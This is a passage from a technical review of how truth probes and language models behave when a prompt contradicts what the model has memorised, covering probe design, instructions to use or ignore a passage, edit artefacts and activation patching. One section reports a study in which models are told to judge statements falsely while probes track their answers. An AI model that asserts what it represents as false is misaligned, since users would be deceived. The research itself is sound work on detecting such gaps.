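In newer models, the effect of popularity on answers can disappear. In the same study, with one false sentence placed before each question, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 99 per cent of the time for both the least and the most popular third of subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also showed little or no difference. Only Llama 4 Maverick showed a noticeable one, giving the false answer 95 per cent of the time for the least popular third and 72 per cent for the most popular.

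The effect returned when the models answered before seeing the false sentence. GPT-5.5 switched its answer on 95 per cent of the least popular subjects and 71 per cent of the most popular, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost the same gap. Gemini still switched nearly every time. So most of these models are more confident about some facts than others, but a single false sentence before the question was enough to hide the difference.

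Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models on capital cities, again with one false sentence. In 17 of them, the memory answer was clearly more common for countries that people write about more often. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such trend, but they almost never gave the memory answer in the standard format, so a trend could hardly have appeared. When the researchers replaced the question with an opening such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is", both models gave the memory answer about 95 per cent of the time, which shows that they had stored the capitals even though their output in the standard format gave no sign of it.

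The same study includes cases where the memory was missing. Without a false sentence in the context, GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models never correctly named who wrote a book. So the fact that they almost never gave the memory answer after a false sentence isn't evidence that they relied strongly on the context.

### When a probe and an output disagree

If a probe favours Paris while the model answers London, this does not necessarily show that the model knows the truth and is saying something else. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined how often the probe and the model are both confident when they disagree. The study trained linear probes on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using three sets of questions and statements without planted contradictions, and compared the probes' outputs with the probabilities the models gave to the answers.

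The probes were more accurate than the model's output on all three sets, sometimes by less than a point. On two of the sets, though, the probe and the output were rarely both confident when they disagreed. The probes' advantage came largely from better calibration: their confidence was closer to how often they were right. Probe and output also did well on partly different questions, so averaging them often beat either alone. On science questions, GPT-J's output scored 84.1 per cent, the probe 88.6 and the average 90.5.

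Confident clashes were common only on the third set, CREAK, which consists of true and false statements. The models' outputs were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would have changed this result. The probes were also confidently wrong on many statements. These models are small and old, and a planted passage may well produce more confident clashes than ordinary questions do. Still, a disagreement on a conflict item is good evidence of hidden knowledge only if the probe is confident and the model had a firm memory of the fact before reading the passage.

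### How weak memories can disguise a probe

Suppose a probe mostly tracks the model's memory but responds slightly to the passage. The passage adds 1 to the score of the answer it names, and a firmer memory adds more to the score of the remembered answer. For the capital of France, memory adds 4 to Paris, so Paris scores 3 higher than the passage's answer. For the Lukhi census, memory adds only 0.2 to the remembered year, so the passage's year scores 0.8 higher. On a dataset full of obscure facts, this probe would score the passage's answer higher nearly every time.

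An overall score can't distinguish it from a probe that responds to the passage regardless of how firm the memory is. Here are two imaginary probes on 100 conflict items, with the number of items on which each prefers the memory answer:

| Probe | Firm memory (30 items) | Weak memory (70 items) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly memory-tracking | 27 | 7 | 34 |
| Mostly passage-tracking | 10 | 24 | 34 |

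Both probes agree with the passage 66 per cent of the time, and an experimenter who reported only that figure would describe both as tracking the passage. An experimenter who tested only famous facts could make the opposite mistake and conclude that the first probe ignores passages altogether.

A stratified analysis, which reports results separately for each level of memory strength, avoids both mistakes. It could go as follows:

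1. Ask the model under test each question many times without a passage, in several wordings. Record the most common answer and how often it appears, and drop the item if this is also the passage answer.
2. Group the items by how often that answer appeared, keeping right and wrong memories apart.
3. Apply the probe without a passage. If it doesn't prefer the memory answer in some group, that group can't show whether the passage overrode a memory.
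4. Apply the same probe with the passage, and with an irrelevant passage of equal length as a control. Measure how far its preference for the memory answer falls.
5. Record what the model answers in each group.

A probe that tracks the passage should score the passage answer higher in every group. A probe that combines passage and memory should score the memory answer relatively higher as the memory gets firmer. A probe that tracks the model's answer could show the same trend, because models tend to give the memory answer more often when it is firm. The most useful items are therefore those where the model gives the passage answer at every level of firmness, as Qwen3-14B did in the standard format. Any trend in the probe's scores would then have to come from something other than the model's answer.

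None of the truth-probe studies discussed so far has reported results this way. Slocum and colleagues came closest when they compared plausible false facts with absurd ones, but that comparison varies the plausibility of the claim rather than the strength of the memory it contradicts. The analysis matters most for datasets with many obscure subjects, such as the PopQA part of ConflictQA.

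## Instructions to use the passage or to ignore it

An experimenter can change a model's answer to a conflict item by changing only the instruction. After the London passage, "answer only from the passage" calls for London, while "answer from what you know" calls for Paris. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests small models on the same principle, keeping the input fixed so that any difference in the response comes from the instruction. Changing only the instruction is useful for testing truth probes because it alters neither the facts about France nor the passage's claims about them.

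### Four prompts per question

The full design also needs a passage that agrees with the model's memory, which makes four prompts for each question. The table shows which city each kind of probe should favour if the model follows the instructions.

| Passage names | Instruction | Passage-tracking | Memory-tracking | Answer-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | Only the passage | London | Paris | London |
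| London | What you know | London | Paris | Paris |
| Paris | Only the passage | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Paris | What you know | Paris | Paris | Paris |

The last two rows are a control. An instruction adds words to the prompt, and extra words can move a probe's output by themselves, as random letters did in the experiments with science questions. Let g be the probe's score for Paris minus its score for London, before the scores are squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Then

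instruction effect = [g(conflict, know) − g(conflict, passage)] − [g(agree, know) − g(agree, passage)]

Suppose that switching the instruction from "only the passage" to "what you know" raises g from −3 to 2 after the London passage, and from 4 to 5 after the Paris one. The instruction effect is the difference between the two increases, 5 − 1 = 4. It should be near zero for a probe that tracks the passage or memory, and clearly positive for one that tracks the answer.

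A truth probe's output should also not depend on the instruction. The probe should favour Paris in all four rows. If the model wrongly remembers Sydney as Australia's capital and the passage correctly names Canberra, the probe should favour Canberra under both instructions.

Models sometimes fail to follow the instruction, so the experimenter has to record their answers. These failures help distinguish a probe that tracks the model's answer from one that tracks the answer the instruction calls for. Jayabahu points out that in the game with allies and rivals, the experimenter can't tell the two apart if the model never makes a mistake.

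### How well models obey

Early researchers mostly tried to make models answer from the passage. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, tested an early version of GPT-3.5 on swapped-name passages, using only questions the model could answer without a passage. With no instruction, its memorization ratio was 35.2 per cent. Adding "based on the given text" to the question lowered it to 16.6 per cent. Presenting the passage as something Bob had said, and asking for the answer "in Bob's opinion", lowered it to 11.0 per cent. Adding a further instruction to that prompt lowered it to 9.1 per cent.

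Adding worked examples that also had swapped names brought the ratio down to 3.0 per cent. Ordinary, true examples raised it from 35.2 to 53.3 per cent when they were the only change to the prompt. With unedited passages, the model gave the right answer about as often with the plain prompt (92.1 per cent) as with Bob and the instruction (90.5 per cent).

The Bob prompt also changes the question, though, by asking for Bob's opinion. If Bob says that London is the capital of France, the answer "London" is correct and does not contradict the model's knowledge.

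*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tried both instructions on 100 PopQA questions, each with one false sentence. When told to use only the document, all five models gave its answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still sometimes gave the document's answer. The rate was 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 12 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 51 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 71 per cent for DeepSeek V3. Gemini's low rate is surprising, because in the same paper it nearly always abandoned its own earlier answer when a new source disagreed. Following the new source was apparently a default that an instruction could override. However, the prompt that asked for the models' own knowledge also warned that the document might contain errors. This warning is evidence about the passage, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that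 of the instruction.

A prompt can also ask for both answers. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write short descriptions of things it knew about, then swapped a name in each. They asked the model to answer a question about the altered part from the context and from its own knowledge "respectively". It got both answers right only 3.1 per cent of the time, mainly because it usually gave just one. A prompt that separated the two sources with words like "solely" and "disregard", and had the model repeat the question in between, raised this to 56.9 per cent. GPT-4 got both right 5.7 per cent of the time with the plain request and 65.6 per cent when it first wrote down relevant knowledge. So when a model seems to have lost its memory answer, a clearer prompt may be enough to get it.

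### The same knowledge in different tasks

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, held the model's knowledge fixed and varied how much the task depended on the passage or on memory. They started with questions that have more than one acceptable answer, and kept those where the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected another across several wordings. A passage supporting the accepted answer agrees with the model's memory, and one supporting the rejected answer is a plausible contradiction. They had GPT-4o write implausible contradictions, such as a passage attributing the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to an alien dance party.

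The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B on multiple-choice questions. The correct choice is the passage answer in the middle column and the memory answer in the last column.

| Passage | Told to use only the passage | Told to use only its own belief |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with memory | 87.4% | 76.7% |
| Plausible contradiction | 70.2% | 25.7% |
| Plausible contradiction with a rationale | 85.5% | 4.1% |
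| Implausible contradiction | 41.6% | 48.4% |

Neither instruction fully stopped the models from using the other source. When told not to use outside knowledge, Qwen often failed to give the passage's answer if the passage was implausible. It also usually failed to give its memory answer when asked for its own belief after a plausible passage. GPT-5.2's drop to 33.7 per cent, mentioned earlier, was on this own-belief task, where its accuracy with implausible passages was 71.8 per cent. Conflict did little harm on a task that only required copying a sentence from the passage, and all five open models scored higher with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with their memory.

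The rationale in the third row was text added to the passage, explaining why the passage's answer was right and the model's was wrong. Adding it raised accuracy on the passage task in four of the five open models and lowered accuracy on the own-belief task in all five. Repeating the passage until it was about as long as the version with the rationale also raised accuracy on the passage task, but lowered it less on the own-belief task. An experimenter who adds arguments to make a passage more convincing should therefore expect the "what you know" instruction to work less well. Sun and colleagues did not test whether asking the model itself to reason has the same effect.

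Stronger wording helped only a little. When the contradictions were plausible, Mistral-7B's accuracy on the own-belief task rose from 18.5 per cent with a weak instruction to 23.1 per cent with one that used phrases like "You MUST strictly and exclusively".

Instructions to ignore memory can also fail when a model acts as a grader. Sun and colleagues told GPT-4o to compare answers with a reference and not to check facts, but it marked one answer about toothache as wrong because the answer repeated harmful remedies, including motor oil. Researchers who use a model to score answers to false passages therefore need to check some of the scores by hand.

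These plausible contradictions are hard to use for testing a truth probe, because a probe that favours the passage answer may be right. For example, one question is about what most people in the village of Kodimunai do for a living, and the sources support both fishing and a mix of professions such as IT and medicine. The implausible passages are more suitable, provided the experimenter checks that the memory answer is true.

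### What an instruction does to a truth direction

Poulis and colleagues studied the models' activations, which the behavioural results don't cover. They compared probes trained on bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France," with probes trained on the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They tested every layer of four instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The nine tasks covered simple, negated and joined statements about cities, statements about how many listed cities are in a country, and arithmetic with one to three operations.

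In Llama-3.1-8B, the two prompts gave very different truth directions in the early and middle layers. For the simple, negated and joined city statements, the directions were almost at right angles. For counting and arithmetic, the directions became more similar in the last layers. Probes trained with differently worded requests to judge a statement were closely aligned with one another.

Different directions can still classify equally well. If true statements lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), probes along the first and second axes are perpendicular, but both classify every statement correctly. Poulis and colleagues therefore also applied the bare-statement probes to activations from the instructed prompt. Accuracy fell sharply at particular layers on simple and negated city statements. It fell by a consistently large amount on the counting tasks and by less on arithmetic.

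The instruction also improved transfer between some tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred only weakly to the simple, negated and joined city statements when the prompt contained no instruction. With an instruction, its average AUROC on these statements was 0.96. For a probe trained on one-operation arithmetic, the average rose from 0.96 to 1.0. In the Gemma models, the improvement was clearest for probes trained on counting. None of the instructions made probes transfer well to counting over longer lists.

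Much of the change in direction depended on the word "Answer". When the researchers removed it and kept "Is the following correct?", the directions were again close to those from bare statements. Neutral prompts that ended in "Answer:" also changed the direction, including one that began with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright." They changed it less than requests to judge the statement did, and they didn't improve transfer in the same way.

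"Answer:" may make the model prepare its reply at the token the probe reads, so that the instructed probes partly detect the coming "yes" or "no". That would also explain why they transfer better between tasks, since the reply is the same kind of word in each. The study can't settle this, because it didn't analyse the models' outputs, and a correct answer here always matches the statement's truth value.

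Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to judge statements incorrectly. On simple statements, this lowered accuracy from 97 to 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 98 to 16 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. Mistral-7B mostly ignored the instruction, and its accuracy fell only from 96 to 92 per cent. Probes could predict the Llama and Gemma models' "True" or "False" output under every instruction, most accurately around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

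Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal survives and that later layers switch the answer. But they trained a separate probe for each instruction to predict the model's output, so their result shows only that a probe can predict the coming answer. It doesn't show that one fixed direction still tracks the truth when the instruction changes. The "opposite day" experiment is better evidence for that, since a single probe trained on both settings separated true from false answers in each.

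### Three explanations for a changed verdict

If a probe favours Paris under one instruction and London under the other, there are at least three possible explanations:

- The instruction changed the model's answer, and the probe was reading the answer.
- The instruction changed where truth is encoded, so the probe no longer reads it correctly.
- The instruction changed which statement the model is judging. Told to use only the passage, the model may be evaluating "According to the passage, London is the capital of France," which is true.

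An experimenter can separate these by scoring one frozen probe under both instructions and comparing it with probes refitted for each instruction. Both comparisons need passages that agree with the model's memory as well as passages that contradict it.

| Frozen probe, agreeing passages | Frozen probe, conflict items | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate under both instructions | Same verdict under both | Accurate | The instruction changed only the answer, and the probe doesn't read it |
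| Inaccurate under one instruction | Unreliable under that instruction | Accurate | Truth is encoded along a different direction |
| Accurate under both instructions | Verdict follows the instruction | Accurate | The probe reads the answer, or the model is judging a different statement |

The last row needs one more test. The experimenter can write out the statement to be judged, as "According to the passage, London is the capital of France" or "In reality, London is the capital of France", and ask for a correct verdict in half the trials and an incorrect one in the rest. The probe's output should reverse with the requested verdict if it tracks the model's answer, but if it tracks the truth of the statement, it should score the first as true and the second as false whichever verdict is requested.

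Jayabahu's results show why refitted probes alone can mislead. Across 14 system prompts for the same Llama-3.1-8B model, probes refitted for each prompt had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on conversations with rivals. A single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, so most of the apparent reversals came from refitting. But frozen probes can also fail: the AUROC of one trained on a task where the prompt stated the secret bit fell to 0.282 on a task where the model had to infer it, although probes refitted to the new task reached 1.000.

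The refitted probes also need training data that include cases where the model's answer differs from the truth. Conflict items with the instruction "answer only from the passage" provide these cases, because the model answers London when the correct label is Paris. With the instruction "answer from what you know", a model that knows the facts and follows the instruction gives the true answer.

A search found no study that probes for truth while varying whether the model is told to use or ignore a contradicting passage. *How Context Shapes Truth* comes closest, but its instructions are about whether to support or refute a statement, not which source to use. It also leaves out the cases where the model disobeyed, which would be useful here. Neither Poulis and colleagues nor Long and colleagues used passages. We therefore don't know whether a probe trained on ordinary facts would still favour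 Paris when the model is told to answer only from the London passage. Label-free methods sorted political statements by leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, so asking for the truth may not be enough to make a probe detect it.

The position of the instruction provides a further control. Each token can attend only to earlier ones, so an instruction placed after the passage cannot change any activation within it. If a probe's output changes only when the instruction comes first, the instruction has probably affected how the model processes the passage. If the output changes just as much when the instruction comes last, the difference must arise after the passage, while the model is computing its answer.

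## Telltale signs of edited passages

When an experimenter replaces "Paris" with "London" in a passage about the capital of France, the passage becomes both false and edited. Suppose a dataset pairs original passages, all true, with swapped-name passages, all false, and a probe scores the claim each passage makes. The probe can get every item right by detecting the swap, without using any information about France. The labels "edited" and "false" coincide on such data, so this is another case of what Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A probe that had learned to detect edits would not help identify false passages written from scratch.

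### What gives an edit away

An edit can leave several kinds of trace:

- The grammar can break. The software that Longpre and colleagues wrote produced "There are 1000 sq metres farmers" and a river called the His Airness.
- The new name can clash with the rest of the paragraph. In one edited passage, New Amsterdam defeats the Bay of Pigs invasion.
- The new name can be improbable where it stands. In a passage about the First World War, a model would give "Taiwan" a very low probability after "The United States declared war on".
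- Parts of the old answer can survive. Software that replaces "Paris" everywhere may leave "Parisian", just as the Washington Monument survived in the passage that made London the American capital.
- The model can become less confident in its own answer.

Larger models may react more strongly to these traces. With swapped-name passages, Llama-2-70B and Vicuna-33B kept their memory answers more often than the 7-billion-parameter versions. Xie and colleagues suspect that larger models are more sensitive to incoherent text. If so, a probe that detects edits should also score higher on larger models, and the higher score could be mistaken for evidence that those models represent truth more clearly.

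One way to remove leftover mentions of the original is to replace every name in a document. *MemoReason* (2026) compares full replacement with partial replacement. On one class of questions, all nine models tested reasoned significantly worse with fictitious documents, with drops of around 10 per cent where the question required inference. So even full replacement can change how well a model reasons about a text.

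Careful editing can fix a passage's grammar, but a model that knows the capital of France will still assign "London" a low probability. This is a problem for truth probes in general, because models usually assign true statements a higher probability than false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues list style, topic and frequency among the features that correlate with truth in natural text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests truth probes on statements that look less and less like training text, and concludes that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance to that text.

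von Klinski and colleagues built a test that pulls truth and probability apart. They gave models a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, along with examples of such answers, so that the false answer to the next question became more probable than the true one. In two other tests, the true answer went against a persona's beliefs or broke a formatting instruction. Each of the eight existing probes they tried failed at least one of the three tests. Their own probe, whose training data included answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three.

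### How much confidence drops

Longpre and colleagues measured how editing a passage affected the confidence of a T5 model trained on Natural Questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the model's answer after it read the original passage with the probability of its answer after it read the edited one. The table shows how often the model was more confident with the original, grouped by what it answered after the edit.

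| Questions | Original answer | Substitute | Something else | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 63.3% | 69.9% | 87.1% | 74.2% |
| New questions, answers seen in training | 62.0% | 70.2% | 85.9% | 74.4% |
| New questions, answers not seen in training | 66.7% | 52.0% | 83.5% | 64.1% |
| News questions | 75.7% | 60.8% | 77.1% | 68.5% |

On training questions, a program that received both versions of a passage could identify the edited one about 74 per cent of the time just by picking the version with the lower confidence. If edits had no effect on confidence, we would expect it to be right about 50 per cent of the time.

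On the questions behind the 52.0 per cent figure, the model probably had no memorised answer, but it still read the substitute from the passage. Its confidence hardly fell, which suggests that awkward editing alone did little and that much of the drop elsewhere came from the contradiction. However, Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. This favours questions on which it happened to be confident, so some drop would appear even if the edits were harmless. A similar table for alias edits would show how large that effect is, but theirs covers only false substitutes.

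### Detecting a conflict from activations

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, trained linear probes to tell whether the passage in a prompt supported or contradicted the model's memory. Their main test used Llama-3-8B and NQSwap, a set of passages with swapped names based on the work of Longpre and colleagues. They read the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model started to answer.

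The probes were at chance in the earliest layers and began to improve around layer 8. They reached about 90 per cent accuracy at layers 13 and 14, then declined slightly. Llama-2-7B showed the same trend on NQSwap and two other datasets, including ConflictQA. No question appeared in both the training and test data, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model has an internal mechanism for identifying conflicts. They may well be right, but the probes could have been detecting awkward text, because in NQSwap every contradicting passage is edited and every supporting one is an original. The pattern across layers doesn't rule this out. The prompts presumably all end in the same token, so attention has to carry information about the passage to that token before a probe can read it there, whether the information is about a grammatical slip or a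 contradiction.

ConflictQA avoids swapped names, but the model under test normally writes the supporting passages and ChatGPT writes the opposing ones, so a probe could learn to distinguish the two models' writing. Only in the part of the dataset built for ChatGPT did one model write both kinds of passage, and the answers ChatGPT gave from memory there may not match Llama's.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trained conflict probes on single statements from before and after an edit. This removes some of the cues, because a single statement has no surrounding paragraph to clash with. The probes were 97 to 98 per cent accurate on new statements from the same dataset and 80 to 89 per cent accurate on three sets of conflicting passages. A random probe scored 49.6 per cent, so the trained probes had learned something, but they could have learned to recognise improbable statements.

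### Predicting which source will win

A probe can't succeed by detecting edits if every passage in its data is edited. Zhao and colleagues trained a second set of probes only on contradicting passages, to predict whether the model would give the passage's answer or the one from memory. These probes did best around layers 16 and 17, slightly later than the conflict probes. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model first detects a conflict and then decides which source to use. The gap of a few layers is weak evidence for this, because the upcoming answer may just be harder to detect in earlier layers.

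They also found that between layers 20 and 30 of Llama-3-8B, a few numbers in each activation accounted for more of its total size when the model was about to give the passage's answer. The total size itself did not differ significantly.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) made a similar prediction with short prompts in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*. One prompt states that Microsoft owns the website Goodreads, then begins the same sentence again for the model to complete. The small model Phi-1.5 answered "Amazon" from memory. Each false answer used in the prompts, such as Microsoft, was one of the three to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities for that kind of fact.

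Tighidet and colleagues trained linear probes on four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. They sorted the facts into eight groups, such as geography and religion, and tested each probe on a group it had not been trained on. They also kept the training and test data from sharing similar subjects or answers. The best accuracy was 87 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for chance. It came from Pythia-1.4B at layer 15, at the words that express the relation (such as "is owned by") in the unfinished sentence. The models seldom answered from memory, so the balanced datasets were small, and accuracy varied with the random choice of examples, in some cases with a standard deviation of 11 points.

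As a control, they probed the first token of the prompt, which comes before the false claim, and accuracy was about 50 per cent, as expected. But the first token is often only part of the subject's name, so this control doesn't rule out a probe that detects how familiar the subject is. Familiarity could well help, because the models answered from memory more often when the subject was common in The Pile, a large public collection of training text. Probing the last token of the subject's first mention would be a better test.

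### Where an answer came from and how a conflict was settled

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object to training such probes on prompts that contradict what the model knows. When Phi-1.5 answers "Amazon" after reading "Microsoft", a probe could detect either that the answer came from memory or that the model rejected the prompt's claim. Because both descriptions apply to exactly the same prompts, a probe trained on them may have learned how the model settles conflicts, and could fail when there is no conflict.

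Their alternative dataset, AttriWiki, makes only one source available at a time, either the passage or the model's memory. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages, chose names from the text, and tested in three ways whether the model could supply each name without the passage. If it could, GPT-4o-mini removed every mention of the name, so the model had to recall it. If it could not, GPT-4o-mini left the name in and removed a different one. Each passage ended with an unfinished sentence that called for the name. No passage contradicted the model, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote both kinds of passage in the same way.

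Brink and colleagues report macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights both classes equally. A linear probe that combined all layers at the first token of the answer scored between 0.91 and 0.92 on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best score of any probe was 0.96, at the last token of the name.

In this dataset, only answers from the passage repeat a word in the prompt, so a probe could distinguish them from answers from memory just by detecting repetition. To test this, Brink and colleagues took questions that the model could answer from memory and inserted the answer into an unrelated passage. The linear probe's accuracy fell to 72 per cent and a small neural network's to 54 per cent, close to chance. So repetition explains some of the linear probe's success and perhaps most of the network's.

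In the data, an answer's source is also correlated with whether the model had learned the fact, because the model had to recall only names it had learned. When Brink and colleagues supplied a relevant passage for facts the model had already learned, the linear probe attributed 87 per cent of the answers to the passage. A probe that only detected stored knowledge would have attributed them to memory. When the passage was irrelevant, the probe attributed 92 per cent to memory, so it wasn't just detecting whether a passage was present.

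They then applied the linear probe to contradictory prompts like those of Tighidet and colleagues, without retraining it.

| Model | Trained on conflicts | Trained on AttriWiki |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Brink and colleagues suggest that training a probe without conflicts is better. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because their probe also combined all layers and read the first token of the answer, while the other used one layer and read only the prompt. Still, the transfer is good evidence that answers from memory have something in common whether or not the model has just read a contradiction. Both probes identify where an answer came from, which doesn't establish whether it is true.

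### Separating "edited" from "false"

To find out whether a truth probe is detecting edits, an experimenter needs edited passages that are true and unedited passages that are false. A hypothetical probe that responds to both truth and editing might give the following scores to four passages about facts the model knows, where a score above zero counts as "true".

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
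| Unedited | Original passage naming Paris: 3 | Web page that mistakenly names Sydney as Australia's capital: 1 |
| Edited | Paris replaced by "the City of Light": −1 | Paris replaced by London: −3 |

The probe classifies both the original passage and the London passage correctly, so an experimenter who used only these two might attribute the whole difference of 6 in score to truth. Across all four passages, its accuracy is 50 per cent. The rows differ by 4 because editing lowers the score, which would not happen with a pure truth probe. The columns differ by 2 because falsehood also lowers the score, which would not happen with a pure edit detector.

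Replacing the usual name with "the City of Light" is an alias edit. An edit detector should score the resulting passage about as low as the London passage, while a truth probe should score it about as high as the original. Since aliases are often less common than the usual name, the experimenter should compare them with false substitutes that are about equally improbable. Longpre and colleagues tested how alias edits affect a model's answers, but they did not test a probe. At least 15 per cent of the answers matched neither name, though this figure probably overstates how much the edits disturbed the model. In a sample of 40 such answers, 40 per cent were forms of the original answer that the strict scoring had missed.

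A second option is to edit facts the model hasn't learned, such as the year of the Lukhi census. An edit detector that relies on grammar or coherence should still score the edited version lower. A truth probe should score both versions alike, because the model has no information about which year is right. A probe that detects contradictions with memory should also score them alike, so this control can't distinguish it from a truth probe.

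The experimenter can also have one language model write both the true and the false passages, with the same instructions. Neither kind of passage is then edited, so an edit detector should do no better than chance, while a truth probe should still score the true passages higher. Luo and colleagues made matched documents in this way, but studied only the models' answers. Slocum and colleagues did use probes, but they trained the true and false facts into the model, with the same method for both, instead of putting them in a passage in the prompt.

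Even passages by the same author can differ in wording, for instance if the author argues harder for false claims. A classifier given only the text can check for this. Brink and colleagues' text-only classifiers scored about 0.65 to 0.67 on AttriWiki, well below their probes. For true and false passages, the classifier should be simple, such as one based on word counts, because a language model may separate them using facts it learned in training, such as the capital of France, instead of differences in wording.

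### Random labels

A probe may also have memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For their control task, they gave each word a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

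A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language to be a fair comparison. In real sentences "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

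For swapped-name passages, one could randomly label each answer name "true" or "false". This test would reveal a probe that had memorised names, but not one that detects edits, because an edit detector, like a truth probe, would do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

A more useful version shuffles the labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this because its probes could have scored well just by inferring an activation's position. It shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so position remained exactly as informative as before. Probes trained on the real labels still had a higher AUROC than those trained on the shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

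The same method would work for edits. Suppose 80 of 100 edited passages are false and 80 of 100 unedited ones are true. If the experimenter shuffles the labels separately within each group, an edit detector scores 80 per cent on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity is zero. A perfect truth probe scores 100 per cent on the real labels, and a probe trained on the shuffled labels can't be expected to beat 80, which gives a selectivity of 20 points. But if every edited passage is false and every unedited one is true, as when an experiment compares original passages with false swaps, shuffling within groups changes nothing. Every probe then has a selectivity of zero, so the experimenter can't tell whether a probe detects anything beyond the edit.

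### Which studies used which controls

| Control | Edit detector | Truth probe | Published use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias edits | Scores the edited passage as false | Scores it as true | Longpre and colleagues, on answers only |
| Edits to unknown facts | Scores the edited version lower | Scores both versions alike | Longpre and colleagues, roughly, with answers not seen in training |
| One author for true and false passages | Scores both alike | Scores the true one higher | Luo and colleagues, on answers only; Brink and colleagues used one rewriter for a source probe |
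| Random labels for each word or name | Does much better on the real labels | Does much better on the real labels | Hewitt and Liang, on parts of speech |

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* reports a test of their conflict probes on alias edits or on edits to unknown facts. Longpre and colleagues have released software that can make alias edits, so this experiment would be fairly easy to run. If a conflict probe responded to "the City of Light" as strongly as to London, much of its accuracy would come from detecting edits.

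If the probe responded only to London, it could still be detecting a contradiction with the model's memory rather than falsehood. The experimenter would also have to test it on passages that correct the model, such as the one naming Canberra.

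## Switching the model between passage and memory

Researchers can also switch a model between the passage answer and its memory answer by changing the model's activations, without adding an instruction to the prompt. One way is activation patching, in which they save some of the model's activations from one prompt and paste them into the same places while the model processes a second prompt. If the model then gives the first prompt's answer, the pasted activations carried something that helps decide the answer.

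Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, used patching to study how a model switches between answering from the passage and answering from memory. Their prompts come in pairs that share a passage and a question. One prompt includes an instruction to use only the passage, and the other includes an instruction to ignore it. When the passage is "The capital of France is London", the right answers are London and Paris respectively. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model gets both answers right. A model that always answered from the passage would get half of the prompts right but have a pair accuracy of zero.

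After fine-tuning on Fakepedia paragraphs, instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B reached pair accuracies between 85 and 95 per cent. Llama reached about 88 per cent with no fine-tuning when the prompt included ten worked examples. It did much worse on arithmetic, where copying from the passage is often not enough. For example, if the passage contains the statement 5 = 9 and the question is (5 + 1)/2, the passage answer is 5 and the memory answer is 3.

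### Where Llama chooses a source

Minder and colleagues patched only the outputs of the attention steps, and only at the last token of the prompt. They patched between the two prompts of a pair to find where the instruction takes effect. To find where the memory answer enters, they told the model to ignore the passage in both prompts and changed the country in the question, which changed the answer from Paris to Rome. They changed the city in the passage to find where the passage answer enters.

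In the fine-tuned Llama, patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the model between passage and memory, in either direction. When the patch switched the model to the passage, the passage answer remained improbable until after layer 24, so layers 12 to 16 probably don't supply the answer. Layer 24 also seemed essential for loading either answer. Minder and colleagues suggest that the model first encodes which source to use, and that later layers use this to retrieve the answer.

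### A one-dimensional switch

If the model records its choice along a single direction, changing one number should change the source. Let h be the activation at the last token after layer 16, and let u be a direction of length 1. The intervention is

h′ = h − (u · h)u + c u

This replaces h's component along u with c and leaves the rest of h unchanged. To find u, Minder and colleagues adjusted it until copying only this component between the prompts of a pair also switched the answer. They then deleted the instruction from the prompt and set c to 6 to make the model answer from the passage, or to −6 to make it answer from memory.

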